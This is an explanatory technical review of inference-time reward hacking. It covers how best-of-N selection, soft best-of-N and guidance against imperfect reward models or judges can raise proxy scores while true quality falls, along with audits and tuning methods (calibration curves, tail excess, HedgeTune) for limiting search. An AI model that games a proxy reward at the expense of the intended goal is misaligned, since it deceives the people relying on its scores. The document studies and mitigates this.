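# Reducing search and steering at runtime when the reward model or judge is unreliable

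## How choosing the best-scored output can go wrong

A language model's output is partly random, so running the model several times on one prompt gives different answers. A second model can then score the answers so that the system returns the one with the highest score. Researchers call this inference-time or test-time scaling. It needs no retraining, and it often raises accuracy a good deal on tasks like mathematics.

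An *evaluator* is the model that scores outputs. Its score is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality that the score should track, such as whether a math answer is right or whether a reader would find the reply helpful. No evaluator matches the true reward everywhere, so a system that searches hard for high scores tends to select outputs that the evaluator overrates. Past some point, the scores can keep rising while actual quality falls, which is called *reward hacking*. A deployed system has access only to the scores, so the practical question is whether it can detect when its evaluator has become unreliable for a given input, and search less in response.

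### Evaluators and what systems do with their scores

A *scalar reward model* is a language model with an output layer that gives one number for a prompt and a response. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which a person or a stronger model has marked the better one. A *language-model judge* writes its evaluation as text, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or a choice between two responses, often after a critique. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classifies evaluators by the form of their output and, separately, by how finely they score, so a judge that grades individual steps is both a language-model judge and a process reward model.

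*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten judges with reward models on math, code and instruction following. For each prompt, the evaluator chose among one greedy response (the most probable token at every step) and nine random samples. A score of 0 means doing no better than always returning the greedy response, and 1 means always finding the best of the ten. The best judge averaged 0.18 and the best scalar reward model 0.11, while four of the ten judges scored below 0. On partial solutions, the best process reward model reached 0.20 and the best judge 0.14. The judges date from 2024 and have at most 70 billion parameters, but the scores are so far below 1 that evaluator error looks like the norm.

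The simplest use of the scores is *best-of-N*: draw N candidates independently from the base model, score each one, and return the candidate with the highest score. *Soft best-of-N*, which Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, also draws N candidates but then picks one at random, with a probability that grows exponentially in its score:

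$$\Pr(\text{pick } i) = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/T}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the proxy reward of candidate $i$ and $T$ is a temperature. Take four candidates with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. At $T = 1$ the top one wins about 64% of the time, and at $T = 5$ only about 33%. As $T$ goes to zero the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as $T$ grows without limit it becomes a blind draw, which is the same as using the base model alone. (Some papers write the formula with an inverse temperature, so that a larger value means harder selection.)

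Systems can also apply the evaluator before an answer is finished. In the step-level beam search that Zhou and colleagues tested, the model writes ten possible first steps, the evaluator keeps the five it scores highest, the model continues each of those in two ways, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end. The evaluator's errors can therefore affect the result in every round, and it has to score unfinished solutions.

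*Guidance* uses the score to change the generation itself. In text, it shifts the next-token probabilities toward continuations with a better predicted score. In image diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many small steps, it nudges each step in the direction that raises the score. The ideal target is the base model's distribution with each output reweighted by $e^{r/T}$. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that computing this exactly, token by token, would require a sum over every possible continuation, so practical methods approximate it. Soft best-of-N approximates the same target from samples, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Selection and guidance are therefore closely related, and a bad evaluator can make either one go wrong.

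### Optimization pressure

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a system favors high-scoring outputs. In best-of-N the dial is N, in soft best-of-N it is N together with the temperature, and in guidance it is the weight on the score. To put these on one axis, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between what the system returns and what the base model would have produced unaided:

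$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

$\pi_0$ is the base model's distribution over responses and $\pi$ is the system's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero nats means selection has not changed the distribution.

For best-of-N the divergence is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 3.2 nats at N = 64 and 5.2 at N = 512. Each doubling of N adds at most about 0.7 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-N always returns the better one, the divergence is only log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large N is. The formula is close to exact when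 the N samples rarely include duplicates. Mroueh (2024) derived matching bounds for several other divergences in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

The same N exerts different amounts of optimization pressure on different prompts. If the base model produces only a few distinct outputs for a prompt, increasing N from 64 to 512 samples may hardly change the selected output.

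KL divergence also works poorly for comparing optimization pressure across methods, though it is a reasonable measure within a single method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning (training the model against the evaluator) produced far more divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization. A model can also drift from its starting point in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases divergence without adding optimization pressure.

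### The winner's curse

Even if an evaluator is unbiased, noise in its scores makes the highest one too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this for decision analysis in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their illustration, quoted in the encyclopedia-style entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, although the chosen option is worth zero. With thirty options, the overestimate grows to about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Auction theorists call the same effect the *winner's curse*, because the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value.

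In the example nobody is worse off for having searched, since all the options were equally good. What if they differ? Gao and colleagues worked out the case where the score equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. A candidate whose score lies some distance above average then has an expected quality above average by the fraction

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

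of that distance. If the variances are equal, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is really 2 points better. The score exaggerates, but a higher score still means a better output, and so more search still helps. The winner's curse by itself can explain why results disappoint. It cannot explain why they get worse, unless the noise has a nastier distribution than this calculation assumes.

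Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that shrinks each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimate is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyzes perfect shrinkage in a simplified model of reward learning. It shows that if the evaluator's score were exactly the average true reward given its training data, the chosen output's expected score would equal its expected true reward, however hard the system searched. Real evaluators are not calibrated this way. Knowing the noise also changes which candidate wins only when some scores are noisier than others, because shrinking equally noisy scores by the same factor leaves their order unchanged.

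### Errors that search can find

Real evaluators also make *systematic* errors, which are tied to particular features of an output. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the evaluator may learn that longer is better without limit, and search will then select answers well past the length at which extra words help. They class this as *extremal Goodhart*, which happens when outputs are pushed outside the range the evaluator learned from and become *out-of-distribution*. The category comes from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy of the ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target.

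*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. A long, neatly numbered response used half of David's amount for Raymond's and answered 50, but the reward model ranked it first among the candidates. On another problem, the same reward model ranked a short, correct solution 976th out of 1,000.

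Errors like these do damage out of proportion to their frequency. An evaluator might score 999 outputs in 1,000 accurately and give the remaining one a wildly inflated score. A test on ordinary outputs would barely detect the flaw, but best-of-N returns the inflated output whenever it is among the candidates, which happens about 6% of the time at N = 64 and about 40% at N = 512. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) also trace the problem to reward-model errors at the tail of the response distribution. Average accuracy on typical outputs is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator will stay reliable when a search covers many candidates.

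A second distinction concerns what more data could fix. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the evaluator's limited training data. The rest is randomness in the outcome itself, as when two careful readers disagree about which reply is better. Bayesian linear regression separates the two cleanly, and Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, use it as a solvable stand-in for a language model that samples answers for a judge. The variance of its prediction for an input $x$ with $d$ features is

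$$\frac{x^\top \Omega\, x}{d} + \sigma^2$$

where $\Omega$ is the remaining uncertainty about the model's weights. $\Omega$ shrinks as examples accumulate, mostly in the directions those examples cover, so the first term stays large for inputs unlike the training data. The noise term $\sigma^2$ stays put however much data arrives.

The same split applies to evaluators. A warning signal that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty would cut back the search on prompts where people merely disagree. A signal that measures only epistemic uncertainty would miss errors the evaluator learned from its labels. If the human raters reliably preferred confident-sounding answers, the evaluator has seen plenty of evidence for that preference, so its epistemic uncertainty is low even though it is wrong. Gao and colleagues list this gap between the labels and what people actually want as the main limitation of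 their experiments.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Those experiments are the first careful measurement of the whole effect, and they are history by now, since the models belong to the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for the job, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans and called its score the gold reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimized against the proxies and watched the gold reward. It rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward gained over the base model followed

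$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning the last term was $\beta \log d$ instead of $\beta d$. The curve for best-of-N peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. They chose this form using data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it at N = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it held up, which makes it a real prediction and more convincing than a fit after the fact. They read $\beta$ mostly as the cost of out-of-distribution error, and it shrank smoothly as the proxy models grew. A larger base model did not bring the peak forward: models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence.

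The earlier work was less successful at describing how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues studied this in September 2026, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and N up to 8,192. As the number of comparisons M went from 600 to 300,000, the best attainable gold reward grew very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Their theory implies that the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons add at most about 2.3 nats. Even in a set of runs where simulated noise changed a third of the labels, the growth kept the same shape, with a slightly looser fit.

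A gold reward model can also be wrong about which answers are good. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, so the true reward is whether the answer is correct. They drew candidates from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and selected among them with OASST, an open reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, which has harder problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks that are mostly not mathematical. Results from small 2024 models are weak evidence of how large the drop would be for a leading system today, but they show that the same evaluator at the same N can lower accuracy by a few points on one kind of prompt and eliminate nearly all of it on another.

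Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-N and a broad class of similar methods, average true reward has at most one turning point as pressure increases, under some regularity conditions. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the *hacking threshold*. In Halder and Pehlevan's model, the judge's quality determines whether true reward keeps improving with more samples or peaks at a finite N. As the temperature falls, more samples always help for a narrower range of judges, so a judge can be good enough for gentle selection but too poor for strict best-of-N.

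### Searching less when the evaluator is unreliable

That last result is the main reason to adjust the search at runtime. If a weak evaluator still helps under light pressure, a system can keep using it without trusting it fully. The proposal has three parts. A *reliability signal* is a number, computed without knowing the true reward, that estimates how much the evaluator's score can be trusted on this input or output. A *controller* is the rule that uses the signal to set the level of pressure, for instance by lowering N or raising the temperature. A *fallback* is what the system does when even light selection is a bad idea, such as returning an ordinary sample from the base model, taking a majority vote among the candidates, calling a more expensive evaluator, or passing the case to a person.

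Researchers have tried this kind of adjustment at three different grains, and success at one does not carry over automatically to the others.

Adjustment *per task* sets the optimization pressure once and keeps it for every later prompt. Khalaf and colleagues find the best N or temperature using examples with known proxy and true rewards. This takes little compute and needs no runtime signal, but it averages over prompts. If outputs improve up to N = 512 for half of the prompts and start to get worse after N = 8 for the other half, a single setting in between is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

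Adjustment *per prompt* sets N or the temperature separately for each input. This is the most natural reading of a system that detects trouble, and it fits how Huang and colleagues define evaluator error, as the average squared error over the base model's responses to one prompt. It is also difficult, because a given signal value has to indicate the same degree of unreliability on a tax question as on a geometry problem.

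Adjustment *per candidate* changes the scores and leaves N fixed. Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from each candidate's score according to how unfamiliar the candidate looks. The penalty only has to improve the ranking of candidates for the same prompt, so anything that affects them all equally cancels out. If all 64 candidates are equally unfamiliar to the evaluator, the system still returns the one with the highest original score, whereas a per-prompt controller with a good signal would have reduced the search. Conversely, a signal that correctly marks a prompt as unfamiliar may be useless for ranking its candidates.

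## Measuring at what search budget an evaluator fails

The simplest controller is a fixed limit on N for each task. Developers set it by running an audit before deployment. They collect outputs whose true quality they can check and calculate how well best-of-N would have done at each N. They also learn from the audit whether there is any problem for a runtime signal to address.

### The calibration curve

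The audit starts with a few hundred prompts from the task. For each prompt, the developers sample K candidates from the base model they plan to deploy. They label each candidate with its true reward, for instance by running unit tests or comparing it with an answer key, and score it with the evaluator. Then they rank the candidates by score within each prompt. Best-of-N only compares candidates for the same prompt, so it doesn't matter if the evaluator scores all the candidates for some prompts higher than those for others.

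Let $u$ be a candidate's rank as a fraction, so $u = 0.9$ means it outscores 90% of what the base model produces for that prompt. The *calibration curve* $Q(u)$ is the average true reward of candidates at rank $u$. The curve is flat if the evaluator is useless and climbs all the way to $u = 1$ if the evaluator is good.

The curve determines the value of best-of-N at every N. Suppose a candidate sits at rank $u$. Each of the other N − 1 candidates falls below it with probability $u$, so it beats them all with probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the N candidates could be the winner, which gives the winner's rank a density of $N u^{N-1}$. The average true reward of the winner is therefore

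$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Khalaf and colleagues built their analysis on the same density, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) turned the formula into an audit in *Whether or Where?*. The formula depends only on the scores' ranks, so stretching or squashing the score scale doesn't change the result. When N is large, it puts nearly all the weight near the top. At N = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of outputs. Benchmarks for reward models, however, mostly report accuracy averaged over the whole range.

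Take an evaluator that ranks well up to the 95th percentile, with $Q(u) = u$, but whose top 5% consists of outputs it badly overrates, with a true reward of 0.2. The integral comes to

$$V(N) = \frac{N}{N+1}\,0.95^{\,N+1} + 0.2\,\left(1 - 0.95^{\,N}\right)$$

| N | Chance that the winner comes from the top 5% | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.66 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.51 |
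| 64 | 96% | 0.23 |

Five samples work best here. With 64 samples, the system does half as well as it would by returning a random sample, even though the evaluator ranks 95% of the outputs perfectly.

Gui and colleagues also give a formula for the value of one more sample:

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

An extra sample matters only if it beats the current winner, and the result then changes by the difference in the curve between their two ranks. The factor $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the old winner lies below rank $u$ and the new sample lies above it. In the example, a new winner usually gains because the curve rises with rank, but it loses 0.75 if it crosses the drop at the 95th percentile. On average, a fifth sample adds 0.002 and a sixth subtracts 0.006.

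Real audits have K candidates per prompt and not a smooth curve. If $r_{(j)}$ is the true reward of the candidate with the $j$-th lowest score, the average result of best-of-N over all possible draws from the pool is

$$\hat V(N) = \sum_{j=N}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{K}{N}}\; r_{(j)}$$

because the candidate in place $j$ wins exactly when the other N − 1 draws come from the $j - 1$ candidates below it. With four candidates whose answers are wrong, right, right and wrong in ascending order of score, this gives 0.5 at N = 1 and N = 2, 0.25 at N = 3 and 0 at N = 4. When several candidates tie, each one gets the average true reward of the tied group. Averaging over prompts then yields the whole curve from one labeled pool, with no need to run a separate experiment for each N.

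Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ can't have more turning points than $Q$. If the calibration curve rises throughout, more search never lowers the average true reward. If it rises and then falls, $V$ has a single peak, and a developer can safely stop at the first N where another sample doesn't help. The proof resembles Descartes' rule of signs, which uses the number of sign changes in a polynomial's coefficients to limit how many positive roots it can have. $V$ may have fewer turning points than $Q$, since each value of N averages over a range of ranks and can smooth out a small dip in $Q$.

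### What kind of error bends the curve down

When output quality and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, a higher score always means a better output on average. What kind of errors would make the very top scores indicate worse outputs, on average, than slightly lower scores?

Suppose answers are simply right (true reward 1) or wrong (0), and the score is the true reward plus an independent error with density $p$. By Bayes' rule, an answer with score $s$ is right with log-odds

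$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{right} \mid s)}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \log\frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} + \log\frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}$$

An extreme score $s$ can come from a right answer with an error of $s - 1$ or a wrong answer with a slightly larger error of $s$. The last term measures how much rarer the larger error is. Three kinds of error distribution lead to different results. In each case below, half of the base model's answers are right and the error has scale 1.

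With normal errors, the larger error becomes rarer relative to the smaller one as the score rises, without limit. An answer that scores 3 has a 92% chance of being right, and one that scores 5 has a 99% chance. More search keeps helping, but slowly, because the top score among $N$ samples grows only as $\sqrt{\log N}$.

With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, the ratio is constant for scores above 1. Every answer scoring above 1 therefore has the same 73% chance of being correct, so accuracy levels off there and drawing more samples stops helping.

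Errors are *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution. For the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, the chance of being right falls from about 75% at a score of 3 to 60% at 10 and 51% at 100. A very high score is then evidence of a very large evaluator error and almost nothing else. As N grows, best-of-N drifts back to the base model's average, and Gui and colleagues calculate that it does best at N = 11.

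In the simulations, with N up to 512, Student-t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom always produced a decline, however closely the scores tracked quality overall, while normal errors never did. A better evaluator only moved the peak to a larger N and made the decline milder. With the heaviest tails tested, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32.

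The return to the average has a precedent in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which considers keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a much heavier tail, the average quality of the remaining outputs returns to that of the base model. If the error is light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. The paper also proves that in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a model under heavy-tailed error can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the base model and no gain in true reward. Low divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the evaluator's errors are harmless.

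Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrates, but the best ones they found scored only modestly higher and were astronomically unlikely under the chat model. These results are decent evidence against heavy tails in the two models, which are now old and small. They are weaker evidence that search is safe, because the theoretical result that light tails make search safe also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are.

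Errors whose spread depends on output quality can do more damage than heavy-tailed errors. Gui and colleagues prove that when such errors are normal, best-of-N converges to the noisiest quality level, because far from the center, a normal distribution's density depends much more on its width than on its mean. If the worst outputs are the noisiest, perhaps because bad answers fail in more varied ways than good ones succeed, a large search selects the worst outputs, well below the quality of a random pick. In one such simulation, best-of-N peaked at N = 32 and then fell steeply, even though the evaluator ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

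Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reached the same conclusion by treating best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers score higher on average by a margin $m$, but the scores of wrong answers have the wider spread, with a standard deviation larger by $d$. In that case selection first improves and then deteriorates, and the wrong answers catch up at roughly

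$$n^\star = e^{\frac{1}{2}(m/d)^2}$$

This pattern seems common. Yano and colleagues used six leading open reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model. Correct answers had a higher mean score across the settings they summarize, but wrong answers often had a larger variance in score, with a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model as the main exception.

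They use the formula to stop sampling early without labels. For each prompt, they fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far, assume that the component with the higher mean contains the right answers, and stop after drawing $n^\star$ samples. With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the reward model that failed most often in their tests, this method beat ordinary best-of-N on the datasets where accuracy declines and used fewer samples.

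A method that adjusts to each prompt and needs no labels is a natural alternative to a fixed limit, but it has weaknesses. The formula is extremely sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, $n^\star$ is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. A fit to a few dozen scores can easily be off by that 0.25. The rule also never stops before 32 samples, because its approximation is poor for small N, so it can't detect harm that an evaluator already does at N = 5. And when wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones, the rule swaps the two groups. Yano and colleagues add a safeguard against this, which they consider rare.

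### Budgets larger than the pool

An audit with K candidates per prompt can't validate selection at any N above K. Gui and colleagues show that if two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of ranks, their values of $V(N)$ differ by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^N$ times the range of the true reward. A defect in the top 0.1% of outputs can therefore shift the result by at most about 3% of the range at N = 32, but by up to 63% at N = 1,000. For any pool size, some possible flaw would be too rare to show up in the pool but would eliminate the entire benefit of selection at a large enough N. Adding prompts doesn't solve this, because detecting such a flaw takes more candidates per prompt. A rising curve should therefore never be extrapolated beyond the data.

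The audit also holds only for the setup that produced it. In one experiment, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, write 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored the question and answer together, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline up to N = 256. When they gave it only the answer, in the place where a user's message normally goes, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. The clear decline disappeared again when they restored the usual chat layout with a placeholder for the question, so the change of template, rather than the missing question, had apparently caused much of the decline. Developers often change templates without thinking of it as changing the evaluator.

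### A test on 65 pairs of task and evaluator

To measure how often evaluators fail this way in practice, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection with 32 responses to each prompt from four 2024 models (Llama-3-8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o mini). It has about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition math, graduate-level science questions, broad knowledge questions, short Python programs and instruction following. Thirteen reward models scored all the responses, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model.

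The *tail excess* for each pair is the average true reward of the four top-ranked candidates out of 32, minus the average for all 32. A negative value means that the candidates the evaluator ranks highest are worse on average than a random pick. The tail excess was negative for six of the 65 pairs, all involving the Python task MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost at N = 32 |
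|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Ranking accuracy is how often a right answer outscores a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Four of the six reward models score below that, and for those four the best choice is N = 1, which means ignoring the evaluator. Only Eurus shows a statistically clear rise followed by a fall as N increases. Most of these evaluators are therefore bad at judging code in general, which any reasonable test would have revealed, rather than good evaluators that fail only on the highest-scoring answers.

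The Starling row is also a reason to be cautious about judging an evaluator by the distribution of its scores. The same model's scores looked reassuringly normal to Kwa and colleagues, though on chat outputs rather than programs.

The wrong programs that reached the top looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to parse, define the requested function and include a docstring. They were also less likely to contain worked examples or assertions. These are correlations, and Gui and colleagues don't claim that the reward models responded to any one of these features.

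To test whether the audit improves decisions, they split the prompts of each pair in half. If the tail excess was negative on one half, they used that half to choose the best N from a short list between 1 and 32, then measured on the other half how much this limit gained over N = 32. They then swapped the halves. Separately, they tested how well each half's tail excess predicts whether a limit chosen on that half would help on the other. This gave 130 cases, and the limit clearly helped in nine of them. They measured prediction with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case where the limit helped gets a higher risk value than one where it didn't. The AUC was 0.983 for tail excess and 0.972 for plain ranking accuracy, but the difference is well within the statistical uncertainty, and nine positive cases are too few to justify three decimal places.

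In theory, ranking accuracy can miss a defect among the top-scored outputs, as it does in the simulation with noisy bad outputs. This didn't happen in the real data, because the evaluators with bad tails were also bad overall. Measuring ranking accuracy separately for each task would have found the same failures. Unlike ranking accuracy, tail excess shows which values of N are at risk.

A third predictor used only the spread of the top scores, without labels, and reached an AUC of 0.355, which is worse than guessing. High scores may spread out because some answers are much better or because the evaluator is making large mistakes, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two. The result is evidence against replacing labels with this simple measure of spread. Gui and colleagues couldn't run a controlled comparison with more elaborate score-based methods, such as Best-of-Tails, because the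 data lacked what those methods need.

Averaged over all 65 pairs, the limits raised accuracy by 0.0085 compared with always using N = 32. Essentially all of this gain came from the six failing pairs, where accuracy rose by an average of 0.092 (6 × 0.092 / 65 ≈ 0.0085). The search was correctly left unrestricted on the other 59 pairs. Soft best-of-N, with a temperature tuned on the same labeled half, performed about as well, gaining 0.0068 overall and 0.092 on the six failing pairs.

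The result of a tail-excess test can depend on how many top candidates it includes. In the worked example, the top eighth of outputs has an average true reward of 0.63, compared with 0.46 overall, because the good outputs just below the 95th percentile outweigh the bad ones above it. A test for negative tail excess in that band would pass this evaluator, even though best-of-32 returns outputs with an average true reward of only 0.34. Gui and colleagues tried the top two, four and eight of 32 and found similar predictive power in their data. Still, a developer should look at the estimated $V(N)$ directly and use the tail excess only to check that a dip in the curve isn't noise.

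### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues use calculus on the same problem. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the setting where a little more optimization pressure stops helping. It needs only the labeled outputs, not the base model's probabilities.

The algorithm first replaces each proxy score by its rank $u$ between 0 and 1, which gives the same calibration curve as before. It then treats the search setting as a continuous number and writes down the derivative of average true reward with respect to that setting. Finally, it looks for the point where the derivative is zero, using a standard root-finding method such as bisection. For best-of-N the condition is

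$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0$$

The factor $1 + N \ln u$ is positive for ranks above $e^{-1/N}$ and negative below, so the condition balances the reward of outputs that a larger N would make more likely against the reward of those it would make less likely. In the worked example, the root is about 4.6, which rounds to the correct answer of 5. For soft best-of-N, the number of candidates stays fixed and the temperature varies. At the best temperature, the covariance between rank and true reward among the candidates, weighted by their chance of selection, averages zero. As long as that average is positive, relying more on the scores still helps.

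Root-finding works only if there is one root. Khalaf and colleagues rely on their theorem that average true reward has at most one turning point, but they state it too strongly by applying it to any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example is right about the outputs it ranks highest, so that the top 0.1% have a true reward of 1 while the rest of the top 5% stay at 0.2. Then $V(N)$ rises to 0.66 at N = 5, falls to 0.27 near N = 80 and climbs to 0.71 at N = 1,000, so it has two turning points. The proof applies a classical result about a fixed function to a function that itself changes with N. The missing condition comes from the result of Gui and colleagues that $V$ has a single peak if $Q$ does.

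The gap matters in practice because a root-finder could stop at a minimum as easily as at a maximum. Khalaf and colleagues observed some evaluators for which true reward fell or stayed flat and then suddenly rose at large N, which they call *reward grokking*. Plotting the whole curve before trusting a root requires no additional labeled data.

They also introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which is best-of-N with a random N. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one so that there is always at least one candidate, and runs best-of-N with the result. The winner's rank then has density

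$$q_\mu(u) = (\mu u + 1)\, e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

and HedgeTune solves for the $\mu$ at which

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim q_\mu}\left[\, Q(u)\left(u - 1 + \frac{u}{\mu u + 1}\right)\right] = 0$$

Because $\mu$ can take any positive value, Best-of-Poisson can adjust the amount of search in steps smaller than a whole sample, which is useful when the right amount lies between one and two samples. For a given average proxy rank, exponential reweighting has the lowest possible KL divergence from the base model, and Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of that minimum.

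However, Best-of-Poisson can't beat a well-chosen N on true reward, because its result is an average of $V(N)$ over several values of N, and an average is never higher than the best value in it. In the worked example, Best-of-Poisson with an average of five samples yields 0.64, against 0.66 for exactly five. The same limit applies to the exponential ideal when it works on ranks, because it is then identical to best-of-N with N drawn from a Poisson distribution that excludes zero. This may be part of why soft best-of-N and the hard limit had such similar results in the test on 65 pairs.

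Khalaf and colleagues ran three kinds of experiment in their main paper. In a toy problem with a known formula for true reward, HedgeTune recovered the exact optimum. In the second, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and deliberately corrupted the top of the proxy ranking so that better summaries got lower scores there. Even when only the top 5% was corrupted, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% from N = 50 onward.

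The most realistic experiment used 800 instructions with 12,600 responses each. It treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward and used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters. Reward hacking was worse when the proxies had less training data and when a quarter of their training labels were wrong. Where true reward rose and then fell as samples were added, a tuned temperature reached the peak and stayed near it. Some proxies lowered true reward from the first extra sample, and the best setting was then to ignore them. The abstract of the published NeurIPS 2025 version also reports gains on math and reasoning tasks. These experiments show that tuning works when the evaluator is bad and the labels are good, but they provide little evidence about how often a deployed evaluator is bad enough to need it.

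### Labels and averages

Both methods need true labels. For math and code, an answer key or unit tests can supply them, so labeling 32 candidates for each of 500 prompts, 16,000 in all, takes little effort. For advice, essays or long reports, someone has to read the outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language-model judge as the truth, which makes the audit affordable, but the audit then misses any error the two evaluators share. Labeling happens once per setup rather than on every request, so a developer can spend much more per label than at runtime.

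Both methods also average over prompts, and the average can hide opposite behavior. When Gui and colleagues split the Eurus results on Python tasks by the model that wrote the programs, the tail excess was +0.130 for Llama-3-8B and −0.127 for Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess for each of the other five failing reward models also changed sign between generating models. A limit tuned on one mix of models or prompts may therefore be wrong for another. An average of many single-peaked curves can also have several peaks, for instance if the curves for easy prompts peak early and those for hard prompts peak late.

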